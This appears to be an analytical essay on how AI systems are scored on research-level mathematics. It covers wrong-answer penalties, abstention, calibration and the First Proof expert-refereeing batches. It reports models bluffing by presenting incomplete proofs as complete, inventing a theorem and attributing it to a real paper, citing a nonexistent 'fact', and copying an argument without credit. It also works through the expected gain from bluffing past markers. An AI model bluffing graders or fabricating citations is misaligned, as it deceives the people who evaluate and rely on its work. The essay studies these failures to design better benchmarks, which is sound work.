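| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds, but it lowered every model's accuracy. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and deducts points for a wrong one, the check raises a model's score when the penalty is greater than the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. That threshold is about 0.2 points for GPT-5 (7/30) and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro (10/19).

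The open rubric was the only one under which the check improved scores at every penalty, including 0. With no penalty, the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points for each model, but the check takes three model calls per question instead of one.

### School mathematics with penalties of up to 100

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) ran a similar test on mathematics. They gave the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt always allowed "I don't know" as a reply. In four of the five runs, it also stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

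The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. Answering everything is reasonable at a penalty of 1, because the models got 85% to 96% of the problems right and the threshold for answering is 50%. At a penalty of 100 the threshold is 99%, and a model that answers everything with 96% accuracy scores 0.96 − 0.04 × 100 = −3.04 points per problem.

In one example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noticed that a problem about two people's salaries was ambiguous and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then answered 99,076.92 anyway. Mohamadi and colleagues list this as a wrong answer, but it may well be right. Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his pay then rose by 40% to $56,000. If hers rose by the same percentage, she earned 56,000/1.3 = $43,076.92, and their total matches the model's answer. With a penalty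 of 100, a perfect solver scores below zero if more than about 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, so under very large penalties the score depends as much on the accuracy of the key as on the model.

The other two question sets were not mathematical. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the 11 models never abstained in about 70,000 replies. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, several models abstained more often when a penalty was stated. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

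The models were also least accurate on GPQA, scoring between 24% and 74%. Models may therefore abstain more on harder questions, which would be encouraging for research-level mathematics. But even GPT-4o answered 79% of the GPQA questions when the threshold was 99%.

### Obeying the threshold or reacting to the wording

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting only to the mention of abstention, not obeying the threshold. Moon designed tests to distinguish the two. The tests used short factual questions, not mathematics, and 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

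With a stated threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, abstention rose to 91%. A higher threshold should make models abstain more, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it.

Other wording changes also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt gave the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% for two paraphrases. It was 55% when a line in the prompt permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold.

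Moon's monotonicity test checks decisions on individual questions. If a model follows the rule and answers a question at a 90% threshold, its confidence in the answer must exceed 90%, so it should also answer that question at a 50% threshold.

| Decision at 50% | Decision at 75% | Decision at 90% | Belief that would explain all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Answer | Answer | Above 90% |
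| Answer | Answer | Abstain | Between 75% and 90% |
| Answer | Abstain | Abstain | Between 50% and 75% |
| Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Below 50% |
| Abstain | Abstain | Answer | None |
| Answer | Abstain | Answer | None |

Across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, the checkpoints made impossible combinations of decisions, like those in the last two rows, on 13.5% of questions on average and 40.1% in the worst case. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's belief, and that random variation in decisions could add some reversals.

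A model can pass the test without obeying the threshold, since one that always abstains will pass. With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints failed on at most 7.6% of questions, but this rate was low mainly because they answered so few. At a threshold of 50% they answered about 7%. With a calibrated estimate of their chances of being correct, they could have answered 46% and got 71% of those right.

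Poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem. In another test, Moon gave each checkpoint its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to submit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

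To measure the effect of a penalty, an evaluator should change only the size of the penalty stated in the prompt. If one prompt has no scoring rule and the other both states a penalty and offers an "I abstain" reply, the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of offering that reply.

### Multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested whether models abstain on mathematics questions with no correct option. They took 1,118 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and deleted the correct option from each. The prompt warned that there might be no valid option and told the model to abstain in that case. A correct answer would have earned 4 points, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1.

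The researchers looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, which showed that it could find the answer. When the right option was removed from these questions, GPT-5 still picked one of the others 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time.

Changing the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time with a penalty of half a point and 13.2% with a penalty of 2 points. Removing the warning about invalid options, however, raised the rate from 12.8% to 23.5%.

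The models' similar behavior at every penalty is weak evidence that they ignore penalties. Because a correct answer was worth 4 points, the confidence needed to justify answering ranged only from 11% to 33%. Across that range, a model should abstain if it solves the problem and sees that its answer is missing, and should answer if it has convinced itself of a wrong option. The results are better evidence against multiple choice, because a short-answer question has no wrong options to choose from.

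### Flawed problems in SOOHAK

Some problems have no correct answer in any format. *SOOHAK*, the research-level benchmark with 340 sound problems and 99 flawed ones, tests whether models identify the flawed ones. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the flawed problems from submissions that reviewers had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer.

A response counts as correct if it says that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a brief explanation. A response earns nothing if it gives an answer as if the problem were sound, or if it refuses without addressing the mathematics. Neither loses points, so "I don't know" scores the same as a made-up number.

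Each model tried every problem three times. The table shows each model's average scores and the share of flawed problems it recognised in at least one try.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws recognised | Flaws recognised at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
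| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model averaged more than 50% on the flawed problems, although several exceeded 50% when one success in three attempts was enough. GLM-5, the best model at spotting flaws, solved less than a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro. Extra computation didn't reliably help. With higher reasoning effort and five times as many tokens, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of sound problems at least once, up from 18.5%, but recognised 55.6% of flaws at least once, down from 60.6%.

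These models date from mid-2025 to early 2026, so current models may score quite differently.

A system could score well on flawed problems by calling every problem ill-posed. Son and colleagues partly guard against this by averaging the scores on flawed and sound problems, counting a problem as solved if any of three tries succeeds. But a system using this strategy could still get close to 100% on the flawed problems and 0% on the sound ones, for an average of about 50%. That would beat Gemini 3 Pro, at 47.3%, and come close to GPT-5, at 51.3%. A benchmark that includes flawed problems should also deduct points when a system wrongly rejects a sound one.

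### Training models with penalties

If a penalty in the prompt has too little effect, developers can put one in the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition problems from the two hardest levels of MATH. A correct answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. They trained a separate version of the model for each wrong-answer penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 points. Each version then attempted each of 2,538 other problems 16 times. The last two columns give the score per 100 problems when marked with a penalty of 1 or 10.

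| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 80 | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 60 | 35 |

A training penalty of 1 nearly halved the number of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Larger penalties prevented more errors, but fewer for each additional correct answer lost. The scores are slightly inflated because the team used the same 2,538 problems to choose which checkpoint of each version to report.

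The answer checker also lowered scores by rejecting some correct answers that differed from the stored ones only in notation, such as a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. Only 0.4% of the last version's responses were rejected this way, but with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, each one scored 11 points less than it should have. Fixing the checker would add about 4.5 points to that version's score of 35.

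On a benchmark with an open rubric, a single model must adjust to whatever penalty it reads. The team tried to train such a model by varying the penalty between problems and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, against 34 points between the separately trained versions. A version trained at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. A model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as one trained at the average, so training can produce that simpler strategy.

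Moon had similar trouble with OLMo 3 7B on factual questions. After Moon trained it with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. A version trained with four thresholds did answer more at lower ones (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), but Moon trained it only once. Both versions were sensitive to wording, and each answered at least 93% of questions at a threshold of 75% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

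### Collapse into always abstaining

Training with a large penalty can produce a model that never answers. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this twice with the smaller model Qwen3-1.7B, apparently for different reasons.

On medical questions, the version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 91% likely to be right, and none of the medical versions in the study was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered. For a model with so little medical knowledge, answering almost nothing was close to the best strategy.

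The other case was a training failure. The questions were logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the version trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on all of them. But the version trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. Under a penalty of 20, that version scored 0.56 per puzzle, while the one that always abstained scored 0.

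The early stages of training probably explain this. At first the model ran over its limit of 4,096 tokens on about 90% of the hard puzzles, and each time it lost half the penalty, or 10 points. It could avoid this loss by abstaining quickly. The training method compares eight attempts at the same puzzle, so it has nothing to reinforce once all eight abstain and earn 0. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck abstaining too. Its abstention rate on the easy puzzles reached 97% at step 80 before falling back to 10% by step 300.

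For the MATH experiment, the team first trained the model to format its answers correctly, without rewarding abstention, and no version collapsed. A developer could also start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves.

### Abstaining on problems the model can solve

Even without a collapse, a penalty can make a model abstain on problems it could have solved. To measure this on MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the version trained without a penalty did on the problems where each other version usually abstained. The version trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained on 154 problems. The penalty-free version got 34% of these right, compared with 88% overall, so the abstentions were mostly on hard problems.

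The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 878 problems, and the penalty-free version got 75% of them right. Submitting all those answers would still have lost points, scoring 0.75 − 0.25 × 10, or about −1.7 per problem. The version trained with the penalty gave up many correct answers because it couldn't tell them from the wrong ones well enough.

Some abstentions on the logic puzzles were unnecessary. The version trained without a penalty solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts at the same puzzle. In one of these, it followed the same reasoning as the correct solution but stopped just before the end, citing the time it had spent. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers read, the model gave time or effort as the reason. On long mathematics problems, a model might learn to abstain for this reason instead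 of judging whether its answer is right.

Asking again after the model abstains recovers some correct answers. The team gave the version trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and wrong ones from 3% to 7%. If scoring deducts 1 point per wrong answer, this raises the score per 100 puzzles from 74.5 to 85.5, but if it deducts 10, the score falls from 47.5 to 22.5. A harness that keeps asking until the model answers can therefore undo the caution the penalty was meant to create.

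### Thresholds applied outside the model

Developers can also have a separate program decide when to abstain. The model always answers, and the program estimates the probability that the answer is correct and submits it only if the estimate is above the threshold. Such a system automatically passes Moon's monotonicity test, but whether it scores well depends on how good the estimates are.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own models on MATH. They trained a model to state its confidence, using Damani and colleagues' reward (correctness minus squared error), and submitted an answer only when the stated confidence was above the threshold for each penalty.

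| Penalty | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Threshold on stated confidence | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 | Model trained with the penalty | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 10 | Threshold on stated confidence | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |
| 10 | Model trained with the penalty | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The two methods gave similar results at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 10, the outside threshold withheld many more correct answers, because the model's stated confidence was often below 91% when it was right. However, the outside threshold needs only one model for all penalties, while the alternative needs a separate training run for each.

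The estimates may also fail on new kinds of questions. Moon had models estimate whether their own answers were true and adjusted the estimates using labelled questions. When those questions were the same kind as the test questions, the outside threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 50%. Moon then adjusted the estimates using labels from TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and tested the models on PopQA, which includes more obscure facts. At t = 75%, they answered 29% of the questions and scored below a system that always abstains.

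Terven and colleagues got a similar result with a separate answer selector, trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% answered and 23.0% of those wrong with a calibrated confidence filter. On NQ-Open, another factual question set, the selector also beat the filter but scored lower than always abstaining would have. Training the answering model itself with penalties produced no consistent gains.

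The same thing could easily happen in mathematics if a developer calibrated the estimates on school contests and then used them for research problems. To avoid this, the developer would need labelled problems about as hard as the research problems, and these are expensive to write.

### What to expect from frontier models on hard mathematics

The weakest results above probably don't apply to current frontier models. Moon's 12 checkpoints are small, and the 11 models that did not respond to penalties on GSM8K are from 2025 or earlier. The four frontier models that Kalai's team tested did respond to the stated threshold, but that test used factual questions.

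GPT-6.1 Sol labelled all its wrong answers on MathArena's August 2026 questions as guesses, so at least one recent model can often tell when it is unsure. Such a model could also withhold its guesses, but whether it should depends on how often they are right. If each wrong answer loses L points, a model that solves 80 of 100 one-point problems and guesses on the other 20, getting 5 right, scores 80 by withholding the guesses and 85 − 15L by submitting them. Withholding gives a higher score only if L is above one third.

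Overconfidence at high thresholds is more likely to carry over to mathematics. All four frontier models answered too often at the 75% and 90% thresholds, and the top entry on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard has a calibration error of 39 points. Mathematics may reduce this overconfidence or increase it. A model can't easily check a date from memory, but it can test a formula on small cases. These tests expose many wrong formulas but also raise the model's confidence in patterns that fail only in larger cases, such as the doubling of regions in the circle problem.

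A designer can therefore expect a stated penalty of 1 to remove many of the guesses that a frontier model already has low confidence in, and should expect too many wrong answers at a penalty of 9. A small pilot would test both predictions by giving a current model a few dozen hard problems with reliable stored answers, once at the 50% threshold and once at the 90% threshold, with otherwise identical wording. The designer could then count how many problems the model answers at 90% after abstaining at 50%.

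## Grading proofs with human experts

Judging a written proof of a research-level result usually takes a mathematician from the same field, and even experts miss errors. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), an essay on peer review in mathematics, says that correctness is what journal referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs. Benchmark organisers therefore look for problems with short proofs.

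### From unpublished problem to verdict

First Proof ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June procedure in detail.

The organisers asked mathematicians for questions they had answered but not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Because the proofs were unpublished, a model couldn't recall them. The contributors agreed not to show their problems to any AI service that might keep the data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. They also wrote down in advance how hard they thought their problem was and what was new in their solution. The organisers had the contributors try their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and discarded two problems that followed quickly from published results. Another expert then checked each human solution, and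 the organisers chose the final ten problems.

First Proof ran the AI systems itself, so nobody could help them. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, and each solution could be at most 12 pages long.

The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names before anyone marked the solutions. The problem authors suggested referees, and 30 agreed to serve, three per problem. Each solution went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point but had to judge each solution independently. The editors then read the reports, settled on one verdict per solution and published everything, including the referees' reasons.

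Other groups have varied these steps. *PACE* (2026) takes its 51 tasks from 24 papers and hides the titles, reference proofs and scoring notes from the systems. Using published papers is easier than finding unpublished problems, but a model's training data may include those papers. For *RMA* (2026), at least three experts graded the solutions to each First Proof problem in random order. They were told to disregard writing style and length, and they could decline a problem outside their expertise.

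### How marks out of seven can pay for a bluff

Olympiad markers usually award their seven points by following a scheme that lists what each step is worth. A scheme for proving that five points on a circle give 16 regions might look like this:

| Step | Marks |
| --- | --- |
| Each new line adds one region, plus one for every earlier line it crosses | 3 |
| Five points give 10 lines | 1 |
| Every four points give one crossing, so there are 5 | 2 |
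| No two crossings coincide | 1 |

Suppose a system can prove everything except the first step. If it says so, it gets 4 marks. If it instead calls the first step "a standard fact" and presents the proof as complete, it gets 4 marks from a marker who notices the gap and 7 from one who doesn't. If markers miss the gap 10% of the time, the bluff scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 on average. Bluffing never scores less than admitting the gap, just as guessing a final answer never scores less than abstaining under plain accuracy scoring.

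Giving marks for abstentions doesn't solve this. If a failed proof earns 4 marks and a correct one earns 7, a designer who wants an AI to submit a proof only when it is at least 50% confident the proof is correct has to give 5.5 marks for a blank page.

Partial credit works better if graders give it only for work that the system labels as partial. Suppose a proof with an admitted gap still earns 4 marks, but an incomplete proof presented as complete loses 3. The bluff now earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 7 = −2 on average. If a system is unsure of a finished proof and could earn 4 marks by labelling it partial, it should claim the proof is complete only when it is more than 70% sure of it.

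First Proof's referees saw many submissions that a step-by-step grading scheme would have rewarded. Abouzaid's team reports that the AI systems often worked out routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) covered easy material at length, but its crucial step consisted of a vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments and citations to important works irrelevant to the claim. The referees rejected the solution, although they found the writing clear.

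### Verdicts in the style of a journal

In the second batch, the referees chose among four verdicts, much like those of a mathematics journal: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. The middle two are hard to tell apart, and Gilbert, a participant, admits in *First Proof, Second Proof* to having forgotten what belongs under major revisions.

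The editors gave referees who asked a practical test for telling minor revisions from major ones. A solution with an error or gap needs minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician from the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction, and major revisions otherwise. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible, correct solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. One solution that passed under this rule had copied parts of its argument almost line by line, including the labels, from a paper by the problem's author without citing it. The organisers note that a journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately.

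These verdicts give no credit for routine steps, so padding a failed proof with easy lemmas gains nothing. But honest and dishonest failures get the same verdict. On a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. The graders rejected this answer, and they also rejected one from another system that had made real progress on the problem and said clearly that it had not finished.

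| Submission | Marks out of 7 in the circle example | Journal-style verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete proof | 7 | Pass |
| Key step missing, and the system says so | 4 | Major revisions or reject |
| Key step missing, but the system claims to have it | 4, or 7 if the marker misses the gap | Major revisions or reject, or a pass if the referee misses the gap |
| Nothing | 0 | None |

Either scale also needs a rule for how much detail a proof must contain. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two. Under its olympiad rule, a gap is substantial if a nontrivial argument is missing, even when the strategy is right. Under its rule for First Proof problems, the same gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and sketches a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. The same proof could therefore fail under the first rule and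 pass under the second. First Proof's referees seem to have been stricter than the second rule. They asked for major revisions to a solution with a coherent strategy because it had not established its central lemmas.

### The first batch

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment, with no funding and no formal grading. The organisers released ten problems on 5 February and their own solutions just over a week later. Anyone could take part, using any system, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that they couldn't always tell how much a human had helped.

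Two companies' results drew the most attention. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, and six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. (The article also says that both companies posted responses to all ten problems, but Aletheia left four unanswered.)

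Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, designed Aletheia to hold back solutions it couldn't verify. They ran two versions with different base models. Both versions gave no solution to the same four problems, either reporting that they had found none or returning nothing in time. In one of these cases, a final checking prompt had marked a candidate proof as wrong and removed it. The team expected many mathematicians to accept fewer answers for greater reliability, since experts have little time for checking.

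The headline figure of six comes from taking the better solution to each problem, and the team acknowledges using its own expertise to choose. Counting each version separately gives a different result. The table lists a disputed proof of Problem 8 as correct and one misreading of a question as wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong or inadequate | No solution | Score with a penalty of L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
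| Version A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2L |
| Version B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 − L |
| Better of the two | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Choosing the better of the two versions after experts have read both hides three failed solutions. A benchmark that penalises wrong proofs should therefore require each system to choose which version to submit before anyone marks its work.

Version A's proof of Problem 7 shows that a wrong proof can read well. Both of its arguments relied on the claim that a shape's Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape, is even if the shape has a symmetry of order two with no fixed points. The justification works only under a finiteness condition that the proof never established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error fatal and highly concealed.

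Whether to count the four unanswered problems as failures depends on what a reader wants to know. *RMA* counts them as failures when it compares how many of the ten problems each system solved, but leaves them out when it reports experts' judgements of the proofs, because there were no proofs to judge.

### The second batch

For the June batch, the organisers registered a nonprofit foundation, ran the tests themselves and recruited the 30 referees. Nature described the batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems not in the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

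Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, split up the work and check it. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their main model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | No submission | Cost |
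| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | about $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's proof of a result about a random partial differential equation took a different route from the human solution, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

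Repeated errors from OpenAI's servers caused the single blank, ProofCouncil's missing answer to Problem 6. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own report, leaves this problem out of its analysis, while the organisers think a flawless solution would have been plausible. If wrong answers were penalised, a crash like this would score the same as a decision to abstain, so a benchmark should record the reason for each blank.

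Batch 2 had no such penalty, and OpenAI's prompt discouraged abstention by telling the model to work very hard and not to "return until a complete proof is achieved". On the differential equation problem, the model presented its argument as a complete proof, but it relied on a misquoted theorem. The organisers say a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. Momus, by contrast, labelled its solutions to several problems as only partial, though its developers reported technical faults that had corrupted some of its runs.

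If graders had deducted 1 point for every solution that did not pass, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness would each have scored 5 − 5 = 0, the same as submitting nothing. ProofCouncil would have scored 3 and Momus −8.

### The third batch and negative scores

In October 2026, First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing instead of a wrong proof. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They graded correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately, so a proof with poor citations no longer had to receive the same verdict as a mathematically flawed one. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, so scores from different batches are not directly comparable.

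Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relay the scoring rules in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Correctness scores run from −1 to 1, submitting nothing scores 0, and a solution counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5.

Only Siege, a set of instructions from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5, declined any problems. The table lists the other four systems as having submitted all ten solutions because the results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) marks none as missing for them. The costs come from First Proof's press release (2026), which gives none for Siege or MerLean.

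| System | Main models | Correct | Below 0.5 | Declined | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 | 1 | 0 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 | not stated |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | not stated |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | about $2,000 |

By the official verdicts, ProofCouncil solved three more problems than in June. The press release gives the gain as two, which is correct only if June's total includes Problem 6, a problem ProofCouncil could not answer because of the server errors. Reviewers found major errors in all the solutions from Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Adding a harness does not always improve a model's results either. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than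 Astra did alone.

If every submission scoring below 0.5 counted as wrong and lost L points, Siege would score 3 − 2L, GPT-6 Astra 7 − 3L and ProofCouncil 9 − L.

| System | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 4 | −2 | −5 | −20 |
| Siege | 3 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −15 |
| MerLean | 4 | −2 | −14 | −20 | −50 |
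| Humanize | 0 | −10 | −30 | −40 | −90 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Siege overtakes MerLean once the penalty L exceeds a quarter of a point. It doesn't match GPT-6 Astra until L = 4, where both score −5 and would have scored much higher by submitting nothing. Abstaining helps a system only if it can tell which of its proofs are wrong. Siege abstained on half the problems, but two of the five solutions it submitted still failed, so only 60% were correct, compared with 70% for Astra.

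Siege may still have been right to decline the other five. At L = 1, submitting an answer would have raised its expected score only if that answer had a better than even chance of being correct. If Siege was right on just three of the five problems it chose to answer, its chances on the rest may well have been below even. Every problem was solved by at least one system, but that is weak evidence that Siege could have solved them. With five submissions, one different verdict would also have changed Siege's precision by 20 percentage points.

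This example simplifies the real scale. A solution that scores 0.4 counts as wrong here and loses L points, although on First Proof's scale it adds to the total. The real penalty also can't exceed 1. If correct proofs typically scored 0.8 and failed ones −0.6, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score whenever its confidence was above 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. The penalty would therefore deter only proofs that are, by the system's own estimate, more likely wrong than right.

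First Proof's press release removes even this incentive by leading with the number of problems each system solved, up to 9 out of 10. Neither a declined problem nor a wrong proof adds to that count, so a developer who cares about the headline should still submit everything. The organisers could fix this by leading with the average correctness score, or by printing the number of wrong proofs next to the number of correct ones.

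Scoring the writing separately proved useful. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, that the leading system had nine correct solutions but only four full scores for exposition. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Reviewers found the citations adequate in 7 of ProofCouncil's 10 solutions, but in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's.

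### When experts disagree

The best-documented disagreement is over Aletheia's proof of Problem 8 in the first batch, a problem in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists judged version B's proof correct before the deadline. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions and ended up with seven. Five experts called the proof correct and two called it incomplete, with at least one specialist on each side.

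Feng and colleagues found that the seven referees largely agreed about the mathematics. Nobody claimed to have found an error, and most thought two of the steps were sketchy. They disagreed about whether a proof this sketchy was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard the team had chosen. More referees would not have resolved this disagreement, but a clearer standard might have.

Whether a split like this passes depends on how the organisers turn opinions into numbers. Suppose they average the referees' scores and require 0.5 for a pass, as on the scale from the third batch. The Aletheia proof then passes with 5/7, or 0.71, if "incomplete" is worth 0, but fails with (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43, if it is worth −1. When referees use only 1 and −1, at least three quarters of them must approve, so with two or three referees the vote must be unanimous.

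Requiring every referee to accept a proof makes bluffs much less likely to pass but also rejects some correct proofs. Suppose each of three referees misses a hidden gap 20% of the time, wrongly faults a valid proof 5% of the time, and makes these mistakes independently. A proof with a hidden gap then passes 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single referee, and a valid proof is rejected about 14% of the time, compared with 5%.

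| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One referee | 20% | 95% |
| Two of three approve | 10.4% | 99.3% |
| All three approve | 0.8% | 85.7% |

Referees with the same training tend to trust the same "standard" steps, so their mistakes are probably correlated. A third referee would then improve the grading less than if the mistakes were independent.

The disagreements between reviewers that Abouzaid and colleagues describe in the second batch did less harm, because none was about whether a solution passed. One reviewer called a solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. On ProofCouncil's matroid proof, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. The proof relied on a "fact" that ProofCouncil attributed to the literature, but the referees knew it did not appear there. They thought it was probably true, spent a long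 time looking for a proof and concluded that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution.

Referees could report separately whether they found an error, whether a needed argument is missing, and how long an expert would take to supply it. One referee did something like this for a solution about von Neumann algebras (algebras of operators used in analysis), estimating that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it. If every referee did this, the editors could apply the same cutoff to every solution.

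### What a human verdict costs

Thirty referees working for two days make 60 person-days, or about 1.5 for each of the 39 solutions in the second batch. Each solution had two or three reports, so each report took roughly half to three quarters of a day. This estimate leaves out the time spent writing the problems, checking the human solutions and editing the reports.

First Proof gave its referees modest research funding rather than a market wage. At an assumed rate of $500 a day, reading each solution would have cost about $770.

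| System | Batch | Cost of generating one solution | Cost of reading it at $500 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | $12 | $770 |
| ProofCouncil | 2 | $354 | $770 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | $3.60 | $670 |
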